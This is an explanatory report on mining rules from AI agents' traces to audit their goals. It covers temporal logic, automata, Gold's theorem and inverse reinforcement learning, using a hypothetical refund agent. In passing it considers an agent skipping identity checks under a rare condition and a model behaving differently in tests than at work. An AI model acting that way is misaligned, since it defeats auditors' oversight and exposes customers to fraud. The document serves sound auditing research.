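# Mining readable rules from AI agents' traces to audit what the agents pursue

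## Traces, rules and goals

Rule mining uses a program to turn records of behaviour into short, readable statements. Applied to an AI agent, it might produce the rule that the agent never pays a refund before checking the customer's identity. Engineers have mined such rules from ordinary software since the early 2000s, largely to find bugs. Auditors of AI agents would like the rules to also provide evidence of what an agent is pursuing, as distinct from what its operator told it to do or what the surrounding software forced it to do. A rule is worded the same way for either purpose, so it is easy to infer a goal from a rule that only describes a habit.

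### Agents and the traces they leave

A language model takes in text and returns text. To act, it needs software, usually called a harness, that supplies tools, instructions and a control loop. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions and the conversation so far, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply calls a tool, such as a database query, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the model an updated prompt. The loop ends when the model gives an answer instead. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes this loop as common to mainstream harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex.

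*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition of "harness" in the literature, and some writers reserve "scaffold" for what a developer assembles before the model runs. The broad sense of "harness" is the useful one for an audit. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes the harness as fixing what the model sees, which tools it may call and when a run may stop, and each of these can leave a pattern in the agent's behaviour.

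Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical scores. An agent's policy gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history of events so far. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write this as π(a | h), the probability of action a after history h. A reward function assigns a number to what happens. In *τ²-Bench*, a test bed by Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) in which agents deal with simulated customers, the reward lies between 0 and 1, and in the phone-company tasks it depends on whether the customer's phone works at the end. A trace records actions the policy produced but seldom contains the reward function, and a model that learned from a reward function does not necessarily pursue what that function scored.

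A trace is the time-ordered record of what an agent observed and did during one run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide, includes the model's written reasoning in the trace but keeps the outcome separate. For example, an agent can end its run by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

How much a trace reveals depends on what the harness records. In one that *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, a customer-service agent notes that the email and billing address match, accepts this as proof of identity, then finds the customer on a watchlist and reasons that company policy rules out a refund. A log of tool calls alone would show a lookup and no refund, with no hint of a reason. (The written reasoning may not be the real cause of the decision either, but at least it gives an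 auditor something to test.)

### From log lines to events

Imagine an online shop that runs a customer-service agent. Part of one trace might look like the left-hand column below.

| Raw log line | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:14 verify_identity(email, postcode): match | identity checked |
| 10:02:31 get_order(8841): kettle, £42.00, delivered | order looked up |
| 10:03:05 issue_refund(8841, £42.00): done | refund issued |
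| 10:03:09 send_message("…10% off your next order"): sent | voucher offered |
| 10:04:40 close_ticket(5127): done | ticket closed |

The step from the left column to the right is called abstraction, and a log entry with its label is called an event. Without abstraction, hardly any two runs would share a line, because times, amounts and order numbers differ. In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) had the same problem with programs that request and release blocks of memory. They cut each trace into one piece per block and gave every block the same placeholder name, so that every piece became a request followed by a release.

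Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, label the messages in language-model agents' traces by fixed rules. A message that carries a tool call gets the function's name as its label. Without a tool call, the label comes from an action tag or a command word, and if the message has neither, the label records only who sent it and what type of content it held. These rules reduced twelve public datasets to between 6 and 42 labels each. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, use a language model to do the labelling because their agent, which breaks into test computers, types free-form commands. The model proposes categories for the actions and their results, merges those that mean the same, and then labels each step of each run from the merged list.

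Abstraction discards information that no miner (the program that takes traces and returns rules) can recover, so the choice of labels limits which rules the miner can find. In the table, for example, the voucher is mentioned inside the text of a message. A recipe that uses function names as labels would label that line "message sent", and the miner could then find no rule about vouchers, however often the agent offered them.

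### Four forms of rule

A rule is a readable statement that holds in all or most of the traces. The simplest form is the invariant, a statement about values that holds every time a run reaches a given point. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives examples such as a variable that is never zero or that stays within a range. For the shop, an invariant might be that whenever the agent issues a refund, the refund is no larger than the price paid. A miner could find this invariant only in logs that still contain the amounts.

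A temporal rule concerns the order of events. Its usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), in which a formula is true or false of a whole sequence. Of the operators that Neider and Roy (2025), in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, set out in their survey, three matter most here:

- "Always", written G: the formula G p is true if p holds at every step.
- "Eventually", written F: the formula F p is true if p holds at some step, now or later.
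- "Until", written U: the formula p U q is true if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before it.

An agent's run is finite, so "always" means up to the last entry and "eventually" means before the run stops. The operators combine with each other and with the signs ¬ (not), ∨ (or) and → (if … then). For example, G(refund → F closed) is true of a run if every refund is eventually followed by a closed ticket.

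The rule about identity checks translates to (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund. The first part means that there is no refund until a check happens, and the second that there is no refund at all. The second part is needed because "until" requires the check to happen eventually. Without it, a run in which someone merely asks about delivery times, with no check and no refund, would violate the formula, though nothing improper happened. Logicians call this combination "weak until".

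It is easy to write formulas that fit an agent's traces, but harder to find ones that also rule something out. Neider and Roy point out that if the miner has only examples of what the agent did, and none of what it would never do, the shortest formula that fits them all is "true", which every possible sequence satisfies. A miner therefore needs a second criterion, such as preferring the most restrictive formula of a given length.

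An automaton is a diagram of states joined by labelled arrows. It accepts a sequence of events if one can follow the sequence along the arrows from the start. The identity rule needs only two states. In the state "unchecked", an identity check leads to "checked", a refund has no arrow, and every other event loops back. In "checked", every event loops back. The automaton therefore rejects any run that reaches a refund before an identity check. Mined automata usually cover a whole procedure. For example, the one Ammons and colleagues show for network connections runs from creating a connection point, through accepting a connection and any number of reads and writes, to closing it.

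The last form is a plain sentence, such as "The agent offers a voucher when the customer sounds annoyed." A formula or automaton over the event labels in the table could not express this rule, because no label covers annoyance. However, two readers may disagree about whether a given run fits a plain sentence, and making the sentence precise takes many words. For example, a hand-written rule against unauthorised cancellations in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) needs an extra clause to say that an agent that refuses to cancel because policy forbids it has done nothing wrong.

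Readable rules about an agent can come from its instructions as well as its behaviour. AgentPex, the tool in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), extracts only the rules that an agent's instructions state outright, then checks traces against them. Such rules are specifications, statements of what a system should do or is trying to do. Comparing the instructions with rules mined from traces is useful mainly where the two disagree, because the instruction alone could explain a mined rule that agrees with it. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, found a disagreement across 290 runs of a small calculator application. The developers had told a "manager" agent to delegate all the arithmetic, but in most runs it called the arithmetic tools itself.

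### One hundred runs

Suppose the shop collects 100 runs of its agent. Sixty contain a refund, and in each of the sixty an identity check comes first. Eighty contain a voucher offer. Ninety-eight end with the ticket closed. A miner could return three rules:

| Rule | Formula | Runs that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| No refund comes before an identity check | (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund | 100 of 100 |
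| The agent offers a voucher | F voucher | 80 of 100 |
| The agent closes the ticket | F closed | 98 of 100 |

The perfect score in the first row slightly overstates the evidence for the rule, because forty of those runs contain no refund and so could not have broken it.

Anyone who reports one of these rules may be making a descriptive claim, a predictive claim or a claim about a goal, in increasing order of strength. The descriptive claim is that the rule holds in the recorded runs, which can be checked by counting if the traces are complete and the labels are accurate. If every call to verify_identity is labelled "identity checked", including calls that found no match, the first rule holds for the labels but not for what happened in the shop.

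The predictive claim, that the rule will hold in new runs, must be tested on runs the miner has not seen. A rule is spurious if it fits the recorded traces by chance, or because of how they were collected, and fails on new ones. The number of runs also limits how precise the prediction can be. If the agent skipped the check in a fraction p of refunds, the chance of seeing no skip in sixty would be (1 − p) to the power 60. Fournier and colleagues use this formula to decide how many runs to collect. The chance drops below 5% only when p exceeds about 4.9%, so sixty refunds with no skipped check are compatible with a shop that pays out nearly 500 of its next 10,000 refunds unchecked. For the vouchers, 100 runs put the true rate at 80%, give or take 8 percentage points; narrowing that to 5 points would take 246 runs. All of this assumes that runs are independent and that customers keep behaving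 as before.

A model that fits old runs well can fit new ones poorly. *Trace2ST* (2026) tested a standard automaton learner on recordings from industrial controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. The learner's automata agreed with the recordings they were built from at a rate of 0.97, but with fresh recordings at only 0.40. An automaton does not represent elapsed time, so a three-second timer became thirty separate states, and a delay absent from the recording was not represented. A language model that wrote a control program from the recordings reached 0.94 on fresh ones, so the recordings evidently held enough information, but an automaton was a poor way to represent it.

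A goal is an outcome that the agent's choices tend to bring about, even when circumstances change and the agent needs other means. More runs of the same kind cannot establish a goal, because the model, the prompt and the harness stay the same and any of them may produce the rule. *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) quotes a shop agent in which the code around the shop's tools checks identity. With code like that, the first rule could hold in every run even if the model ignored identity.

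To find evidence of a goal, an auditor has to change the agent's setup and see how its behavior changes. The auditor could take the check out of the harness and the instruction out of the prompt, and see whether the agent still verifies customers. If it does, the rule comes from the model, though it may be only a habit. A harder test is to disable the verification tool. If the agent then finds another way to identify the customer, or declines to pay, paying the right person seems to be one of its goals. If it issues the refund anyway, that doesn't seem to be a goal. The auditor could test the voucher rule in the same way, by removing vouchers. If the agent starts to offer free delivery instead, vouchers were a means to some other goal, perhaps a contented customer, that the mined rule left out. For the rule about closing tickets, the auditor would first want the baseline rate, which is how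 often the rule would hold if the agent chose its actions at random. If closing the ticket is almost the only way to end a run, a rate of 98 out of 100 is no sign of a preference.

A small change to the environment can expose a wrong guess about an agent's goal. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes a grid on which an agent must reach a charging tile without touching lava. A standard method inferred a reward function from demonstrations, and an agent that maximised it took a safe path to a charger. When the researchers removed one charging tile, the best-scoring path under the same reward function ran through the lava.

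### Three traditions and their assumptions

The methods come from three fields, which differ in their assumptions about who produced the traces. Specification mining examines a program's runs to infer the rules for using a software library correctly. Ammons and colleagues assumed that a working program has been debugged enough that its common behaviour is mostly correct.

Process mining, the field behind the rule language DECLARE, reconstructs how an organisation works from the event logs of its computer systems. It assumes that these logs record, in order, what staff and software actually do, which may differ from the official procedure. The *Process Mining Manifesto* (van der Aalst et al.) calls this actual behaviour "real processes (i.e., not assumed processes)".

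Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function that observed behaviour would maximise. Its logic-based branch infers a temporal rule instead. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues assume a teacher who is trying to demonstrate a task and succeeds at least as often as random actions would.

An agent under audit may not fit the assumptions of any of these methods. If it misbehaves often, a specification miner will report the misbehaviour as the correct procedure. Process mining avoids that mistake because it describes the procedure without inferring its purpose, but it therefore cannot show the auditor what the agent is pursuing. IRL does infer a purpose, but it assumes that the agent has one, so it will return a reward function or a rule even for an agent that was pursuing nothing in particular.

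## What can be proved about inferring goals from traces

In the shop's 100 runs, an identity check came before every refund. The model may aim to pay the right person, or it may be following an instruction to check. The refund tool may also reject any request made before a successful check, in which case the check would come first whatever the model's aims.

### One rule, three causes

Imagine three shops, each with only one of these causes, whose logs come out the same. By Bayes' rule, an auditor should multiply the prior odds of one explanation over another by the probability of the logs under the first divided by their probability under the second. Here that ratio is 1, so no number of runs would shift the odds, which means the cause is not identifiable from the logs.

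If the harness records refused calls, a refund request rejected for lack of a check shows that the model did not check on its own. A log without refused calls is weaker evidence that the model does check on its own, because it may have read in the tool's description that unchecked refunds fail and so had no reason to attempt one.

To separate the causes, the auditor has to change the setup:

| Change | The model aims to pay the right person | Only the instruction requires a check | Only the tool requires a check |
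|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction | Checks continue | Checks stop | Checks continue |
| Remove the tool's refusal | Checks continue | Checks continue | Checks stop |
| Remove both | Checks continue | Checks stop | Checks stop |

The last row matters because a careful company would have both an instruction to check and a tool that blocks unchecked actions. An auditor who removed only one at a time would see the checks continue in both tests, and might wrongly conclude that the model aims to check. If the checks continue with both removed, disabling the verification tool would help to tell an aim from a habit. These tests assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does at work.

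### Gold's theorem

Even if the auditor ignores causes and asks only which runs the agent could produce, traces may not be enough to tell. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied whether a learner who hears only correct sentences can work out which language they come from. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short version of the proof, which carries over to traces if a "sentence" is one run and a "language" is the set of all runs that an agent might produce.

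The conditions favor the miner. It receives runs one at a time, and eventually every run the agent could produce. After each run, it names one candidate from a list fixed in advance. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right candidate and never changes its answer. It has no deadline, and nobody needs to know when it has settled. The list is "identifiable in the limit" if a single miner would succeed whichever candidate is right and whatever order the runs arrive in.

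No miner can settle on the right rule for every agent if the candidates are "at most one voucher per run", "at most two", "at most three" and so on without end, plus "any number of vouchers". Suppose we show the miner runs with no more than one voucher until it settles on "at most one", then mix in runs with two until it settles on "at most two", and so on. If the miner settles on the new limit at every stage, it changes its answer forever and never settles on "any number", which is the right answer for an agent with no limit. If it fails to settle on the new limit at some stage, we keep showing it runs from that stage. For example, it might settle on "any number" while the runs contain at most three vouchers, and it will then be permanently wrong about an agent that never offers more than three.

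Rules are difficult to infer from traces because another run can contradict a rule that is too narrow but not one that is too broad. For example, a rule that permits every possible run fits every log.

*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) notes that identification is impossible for the collection of all regular languages, which are the sets of sequences that automata can describe. Using linear temporal logic doesn't avoid the problem, since it can express every rule in the voucher example. But Gold showed that every finite list of candidates is identifiable, as *Generation from Noisy Examples* (2025) recounts. Gold also showed that a learner given labelled examples of what does not belong to the language can identify a much wider range of languages, including all the regular ones.

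Johnson warns against reading too much into the theorem. It requires success on every possible order of presentation, including perverse ones that might never occur. Johnson compares it to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which causes no trouble for real calculators. Ordinary logs are not arranged to mislead the miner, so the theorem does not show that mining must fail in practice. But the asymmetry does not depend on the order of the runs, so it affects ordinary logs too.

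Later work looks for ways around this result. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) lets the learner name up to k candidates at once. In the voucher example, it is enough to name two, the lowest limit that fits the runs so far and "any number". One of them is eventually always right, though the auditor still cannot tell which. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) reports a result by Peng and colleagues that identification becomes possible across the standard classes of formal language if the learner also sees the internal steps of the machine that accepts the sequences. A log of tool calls does not record an agent's internal steps, and a language model's written reasoning is an uncertain substitute for them.

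Imitating a language is easier than identifying it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that, for any countable list of languages, a learner can eventually produce new valid sentences without ever identifying the language. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting outputs from outside the language is as hard as identifying it, but that labelled negative examples make detection possible in every case. An auditor mostly wants to know what the agent would never do, which is the harder problem of detection.

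### Ways to choose among the rules that fit

A miner needs a criterion besides fit to return any rule more useful than "true", which fits every trace. Comparing rules with random behaviour would eliminate "true", because a random agent also satisfies it, but would leave many candidates. Each of the usual remedies adds an assumption that the traces cannot confirm.

One remedy is to choose the smallest formula that fits. Without negative examples, that formula is still "true". With negative examples, preferring small formulas stops the miner from stringing together the differences between individual runs. Neider and Roy point out that a formula built that way always fits the sample but fails to generalise. The remedy assumes that the right rule is short in the miner's notation. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot with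 one good run, in which it visits region A and then stays in B, and one bad run, in which it gets stuck in the dangerous region R. A learner may conclude that the robot must start in A and then stay in B. That rule fits both runs but misses the developer's intent, which was to keep the robot from getting stuck in R.

It is also unclear where negative examples of an agent's behaviour would come from. A run missing from the log does not count as one, because the situation for it may never have come up.

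Another remedy is to choose the tightest language, the one that permits as little as possible beyond the recorded runs. With no limit on size, this is the list of recorded runs. The method identifies every finite language in the limit, but it assumes that the agent can produce only finitely many different runs and that the log already contains them all. In the shop example, the mined language would reject any conversation that wasn't already in the log.

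Combining the two ideas works better. Neider and Roy describe a method by Roy and colleagues that sets a size limit and looks for a formula within it that every run satisfies, where no stricter formula within the limit is also satisfied by every run. A fixed set of event labels allows only finitely many formulas within the limit, so Gold's obstacle no longer applies. The method now assumes that the right rule fits within the limit, which depends partly on notation. Size is the number of distinct subformulas. The identity rule, written as (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund, has six, but it would have only four if the language had a single symbol for "weak until".

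Finally, the analyst can specify what sort of rule to look for. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two computer processes that must never enter a critical section of code at the same time. Given a recorded run, an existing learner might return only that the first process starts at its first line, and more runs might not help because every run starts there. The analyst then asks for an "always" rule with no other temporal operators and as many mentions of the critical sections as possible, and their tool finds that the two processes are never in them together. This works because the analyst already knew which events mattered, which an auditor looking for a goal that nobody suspects does not know.

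### Many rewards for one behaviour

Proofs about inverse reinforcement learning often assume that the learner already knows the agent's entire policy, which is what someone mining traces would hope to learn. Even then, the reward function remains ambiguous.

At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The total for a run is the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total.

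If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal. The zero reward is thus consistent with any behaviour, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that no series of experiments can exclude it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) calls the existence of many rewards for one policy "degeneracy" and proposes choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This is reasonable, but an agent may well do something that it only slightly prefers.

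A less obvious ambiguity comes from adding a term to the reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′ leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Here Φ can be any function that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, provided it assigns zero to states where the run has ended.

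Suppose that in the shop γ is 0.9, and that Φ is 10 once the agent has checked the customer's identity and 0 before that. In a run that consists of a check, a refund and a closed ticket, the added rewards are:

- for the check, 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9;
- for the refund, 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1;
- for closing the ticket, 0 − 10 = −10.

After discounting, these add up to 9 − 0.9 − 8.1 = 0. The same cancellation happens in every run because each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The agent does not choose where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same. An agent with a 9-point bonus for identity checks would therefore behave identically to one without it, though an auditor who saw the bonus might conclude that the agent values the checks.

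Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what different kinds of data can't determine about an agent's reward, even with infinite data. A perfectly optimal agent reveals the least, because its behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. An agent that makes random mistakes reveals more if mistakes become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward, because their frequency then shows how much reward they lose. Even then, the data can't determine Φ or how an action's average reward is divided among its possible results. The extra information depends on the mistakes following that exact pattern.

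Their results also apply to the refund tool. If the tool refuses unchecked refunds, the step from "unchecked" to "paid" is impossible, so the data don't constrain the reward for that step. If someone removes the refusal, the same request leads to a payment. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on the state the agent ends up in, as they do here, and a change in the environment alters what an action leads to, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any expected value. So a reward inferred with the safeguard in place can't be used to predict what the agent would do without it. This ambiguity often doesn't matter if the goal is only to compute an optimal policy for the original environment.

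### Varied environments and the assumption of competence

Watching the agent in several environments removes much of this ambiguity. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may want only x, or it may also get some reward from a square y that lies on one of the shortest paths. When the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, the agent goes to y, which shows that it also values y, and roughly how much.

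They also prove a general result for an experimenter who can make any action lead to any state. The procedure first finds the states that the agent likes best and least by offering choices between pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates each round. For each remaining state, it then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. One environment can test many states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 1% of the range from worst to best, about 27 environments would be enough. The scale and zero point of the reward remain arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Amin and Singh consider such a powerful experimenter unrealistic, but an auditor who controls the agent's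 tools and prompts comes closer to having this power than a psychologist studying a mouse does.

The guarantee requires the agent to act optimally in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that requirement in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce that policy regardless.

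The opposite planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Given the reward −R, −p produces the same policy as p given R, because the two minus signs cancel. In the shop, the agent could be described as wanting to pay the right person and being good at it, or as wanting to pay the wrong person and choosing the worst means at every step. Under both descriptions, it checks identity before paying, and if the auditor disables the verification tool, it looks for another way to identify the customer. Testing it in more environments would not show which description is correct, since both imply the same behavior in all of them.

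The second description is about as simple as the first, so simplicity gives little reason to reject it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs turns a program for p and R into one for −p and −R, so the lengths are nearly equal. A zero reward with a planner that always produces the observed policy is among the shortest descriptions of all, because it needs little more than the policy itself. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could contrive a language that favours the sensible description. The proof covers languages in which operations like adding a minus sign take little code.

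The remaining option is to assume that the agent is somewhat competent. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. The choice between R and −R makes no difference to an auditor who only wants to predict the agent's behaviour, since both descriptions give the same predictions. It matters a great deal to someone who plans to train a more capable system on the inferred reward, because the two rewards would lead to opposite results.

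Defining a goal as an outcome that the agent's choices tend to bring about assumes that the agent is competent at getting what it wants. The definition excludes the agent that wants to pay the wrong person, because its choices do not bring that about. It also means that a systematic mistake can look like a goal. Suppose the shop's agent reads 3/11 as 11 March instead of 3 November, decides that the return period has passed, and refuses the refund. It would refuse whatever the product and however politely the customer asked, so an auditor might conclude that it aims to avoid paying refunds. The auditor could expose the mistake by writing the month out in words. An auditor can therefore test for a particular kind of incompetence, but only after thinking of it. No test of behaviour could justify the general assumption that the agent is competent.

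### How much a clean record rules out

The results so far allow for unlimited data, while real audits have to stop somewhere. The shop's sixty refunds with no skipped check were compatible with a skip rate of up to about 4.9%. For n clean refunds, setting (1 − p) to the power n equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate p that remains open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 300 clean refunds, the limit is 1%, because if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty samples of that size would be clean. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 requires 30,000 clean refunds. One skipped check among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

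Only refunds count towards n, and they must be independent of one another. If the auditor got the 300 by running ten scripted conversations thirty times each, and the script largely determines what the agent does, n is closer to 10 and the limit is near 26%.

An agent that rarely breaks a rule overall may also break it every time under a particular condition. Suppose the agent skips the check whenever customers say they have lost access to their email, and one in 1,000 customers says this. A random sample of 300 refunds has a 74% chance of including no such customer. The 1% limit still holds, since the overall rate is only 0.1%, but a fraudster who discovered the condition could exploit it every time. An auditor could discover it with a single staged conversation, but only if they thought to try that excuse.

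The same arithmetic determines how many runs it takes to find out which cause lies behind the rule. If the agent stops checking once the instruction and the tool's refusal are gone, a few runs will show it. Showing that it skips no more than 1% of checks in each of the four setups, the original and the three altered ones, takes 300 refunds per setup with no skipped check, or 1,200 in all. At the shop's rate of sixty refunds per hundred runs, that is 2,000 runs.

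## Tests on software, where mined rules can be checked against the code

Researchers can check rules mined from ordinary programs in ways that hardly exist for language models. They can read the code, use a proof tool that covers every possible run, or change the program to break the rule and see whether anything goes wrong. They have tried all three, and the results show how often mined rules are wrong, and why.

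### How Daikon finds invariants

Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001), in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*, describe a miner of invariants called Daikon. It works in five steps:

1. Daikon adds code to the program that records the values of variables each time a run enters or leaves a procedure, which is a named block of code that other code can call. Engineers call this instrumenting the program.
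2. It takes a fixed list of templates, such as "x is constant", "x is never zero", "x ≤ y" and "z = ax + by + c", and fills them in with every variable, pair and triple available at that point. It also makes up some quantities that the program never names, such as the sum of a list.
3. It goes through the recorded values and discards each candidate at the first counterexample. Most candidates fail early, which keeps the cost down.
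4. For each survivor, it calculates how likely the candidate would have been to survive on random data, and keeps it only if that probability is below a threshold.
5. It removes rules that follow from other rules. For example, if x ≤ n − 1 for whole numbers x and n, there is no need to report that x < n.

The fourth step compares each rule with a baseline rate, using random values instead of random actions. Suppose a variable ranges over 200 whole numbers including zero, but zero never appears in the records. If all 200 were equally likely, the chance of missing zero in s records would be (1 − 1/200) to the power s. After 100 records that chance is still 61%, so the absence of zero is weak evidence for a rule. The chance drops below 1%, the threshold in the 2001 experiments, after 919 records. Ernst and colleagues recommend a much lower threshold for real use, because a miner that tests millions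 of candidates would otherwise report thousands of spurious rules.

This calculation protects against coincidence but not against a poor choice of tests. One of their examples is a procedure that adds y to a stored number. Four of the recorded calls are:

| Number before | y | Number after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 13 | 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |

Three candidate rules fit these calls: y is always 1, the number always goes up by 1, and the number always goes up by y. Only the last is true of the procedure. A single call with y = 5 would rule out the other two, but more calls with y = 1 would only make them look better supported. Those two rules fit because whoever chose the inputs always chose 1, not by coincidence. Similarly, if no test customer bought anything over £50, a miner would produce the rule that the shop's agent never refunds more than £50.

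Daikon did well on textbook programs whose authors had written down the intended rules. For a program that adds up a list of numbers, it found all the stated rules. It also found that the variable for the list's length must equal the list's actual length, a necessary rule that the textbook had left out. But it reported that lists have between 7 and 13 elements, because the researchers had run the program only on lists of those lengths. When they drew lists from a different distribution, the rules specific to the first tests disappeared.

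In their 2007 description of Daikon, Ernst and colleagues say that mined rules reflect the program's intended behaviour, the way it was implemented, and the inputs it received. They consider even the rules that come from the inputs useful, because these point to missing tests. Similarly, an auditor who finds a £50 limit on refunds among the mined rules could stage a conversation about a £500 television to see whether the limit holds.

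A mined rule can also be useful because it contradicts what people believe. In the 2001 study, two programmers were extending an undocumented text-replacement program. They expected one variable always to be smaller than another, but Daikon reported only that it was never larger. This led them to examine the runs in which the two were equal, where they found that the program sometimes wrote past the end of a 100-element array. The error had apparently gone unnoticed despite 5,542 tests.

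Nimmer and Ernst (2002), in *Invariant Inference for Static Checking*, measured how much the tests matter. They ran Daikon on three small programs with three sets of tests each, and used a checker called ESC/Java to find out which of the mined rules it could verify from the code. The percentages are the share of Daikon's rules that were correct by this standard:

| Program | A few example calls | Tests written in 3–5 minutes | Tests written in about half an hour |
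|---|---|---|---|
| Disjoint sets | 65% | 71% | 94% |
| Stack | 54% | 83% | 100% |
| Queue | 37% | 47% | 74% |

Half an hour of work made a large difference, but a quarter of the rules were still wrong even with the best tests for the queue, which executed 94% of its statements. Tests can execute nearly every line of a program without covering the situations that would show a rule to be false. Likewise, an agent may use every one of its tools in a set of runs that still leaves out most of the situations it will meet.

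ESC/Java can be wrong, for instance because it assumes that every loop runs at most once. No comparable checker exists for the behaviour of a large language model, but the harness around the model is ordinary software. An auditor could therefore use a proof tool to find which mined rules the harness enforces, and disregard those rules as evidence about the model.

### Learning automata from common behaviour

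Ammons and colleagues used a learner that builds an automaton from recorded sequences. The learner first arranges the sequences as a tree, in which they share a path until they differ. It then merges states that have similar continuations over the next k events.

Suppose the shop's logs contain three kinds of run: check, refund, close; check, lookup, refund, close; and check, lookup, lookup, refund, close. With k = 1, the state after "check" and the state after "check, lookup" have the same possible next events, a lookup or a refund. In the simplest version of the method, the learner merges the two states, so the arrow for "lookup" leads back to the state it came from. The automaton therefore accepts a run with ten lookups, though the logs contain none. This is a sensible guess, but if the agent actually gives up after two lookups, the merged automaton doesn't show that limit.

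Next, a program called the corer removes the rarely used parts of the automaton. It estimates how likely a run is to use each arrow at least once, and deletes the arrows below a cutoff. Deleting the arrows with the lowest counts instead could remove ones that every run needs. For example, if five runs each go round a loop 2,000 times, the loop has a count of 10,000, but the arrow that starts every run has a count of only 5.

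Deleting rare behaviour makes sense only if common behaviour is correct. Ammons and colleagues tested their method on programs for X11, a system that manages windows on a screen. When a program takes control of the user's selected text, the X11 manual requires it to pass on the time of the event that prompted this, such as a mouse click. Several programs broke this rule, and the miner failed to find the rule when it learned from all the traces together.

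The researchers then added programs one at a time, and an expert inspected any trace that the current automaton rejected. Of 16 programs, five broke the manual's rule. Two of these had bugs, and the other three used the mechanism harmlessly for a different purpose. Without those five, the final automaton closely matched the manual. The automaton accepted four traces without inspection, which saved the expert some work. But the miner found the rule only after someone who already knew it had removed the traces that broke it, so this approach doesn't help an auditor find a rule that nobody knows.

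The assumption that common behaviour is correct is weaker for an agent than for a collection of programs. Different people wrote the X11 programs, so they were unlikely to all make the same mistake. An agent's runs all come from one model, usually with one prompt, so the same mistake can occur in every run. If the shop's agent always reads 3/11 as 11 March, the automaton will show a refused refund as the normal end to those conversations, and the corer will keep it because it is common. The error would show up only in a comparison with something outside the agent's logs, such as the written returns policy or a different model's handling of the same conversations, though a second model might share the mistake.

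The corer creates the opposite problem for an agent that is nearly always right. If the agent skips the identity check for one customer in 1,000, the corer will probably delete the arrow for that skip, even though the skip may be the most important fact in the log. An auditor who uses such a miner should read the runs behind the deleted arrows as well as the finished diagram.

### What the error rates measure

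Published error rates for mined rules range from 5% to over 99%, partly because the miners differ and partly because the researchers counted different things.

In *Specification Mining With Few False Positives*, Le Goues and Weimer (2009) mined rules of the form "a call to a must be followed by a call to b", such as opening a file and then closing it, from seven Java programs totaling over 800,000 lines of code. Their traces were possible paths through the source code, which a tool listed without running the programs. They judged by hand whether each mined rule was a real requirement. An older miner that ranked pairs by how often they occurred together had returned 13 real rules and 2,508 false ones. A later one, which also looked at whether a path involved an error, had returned 68 real rules and 567 false ones, so 89% of its rules were false.

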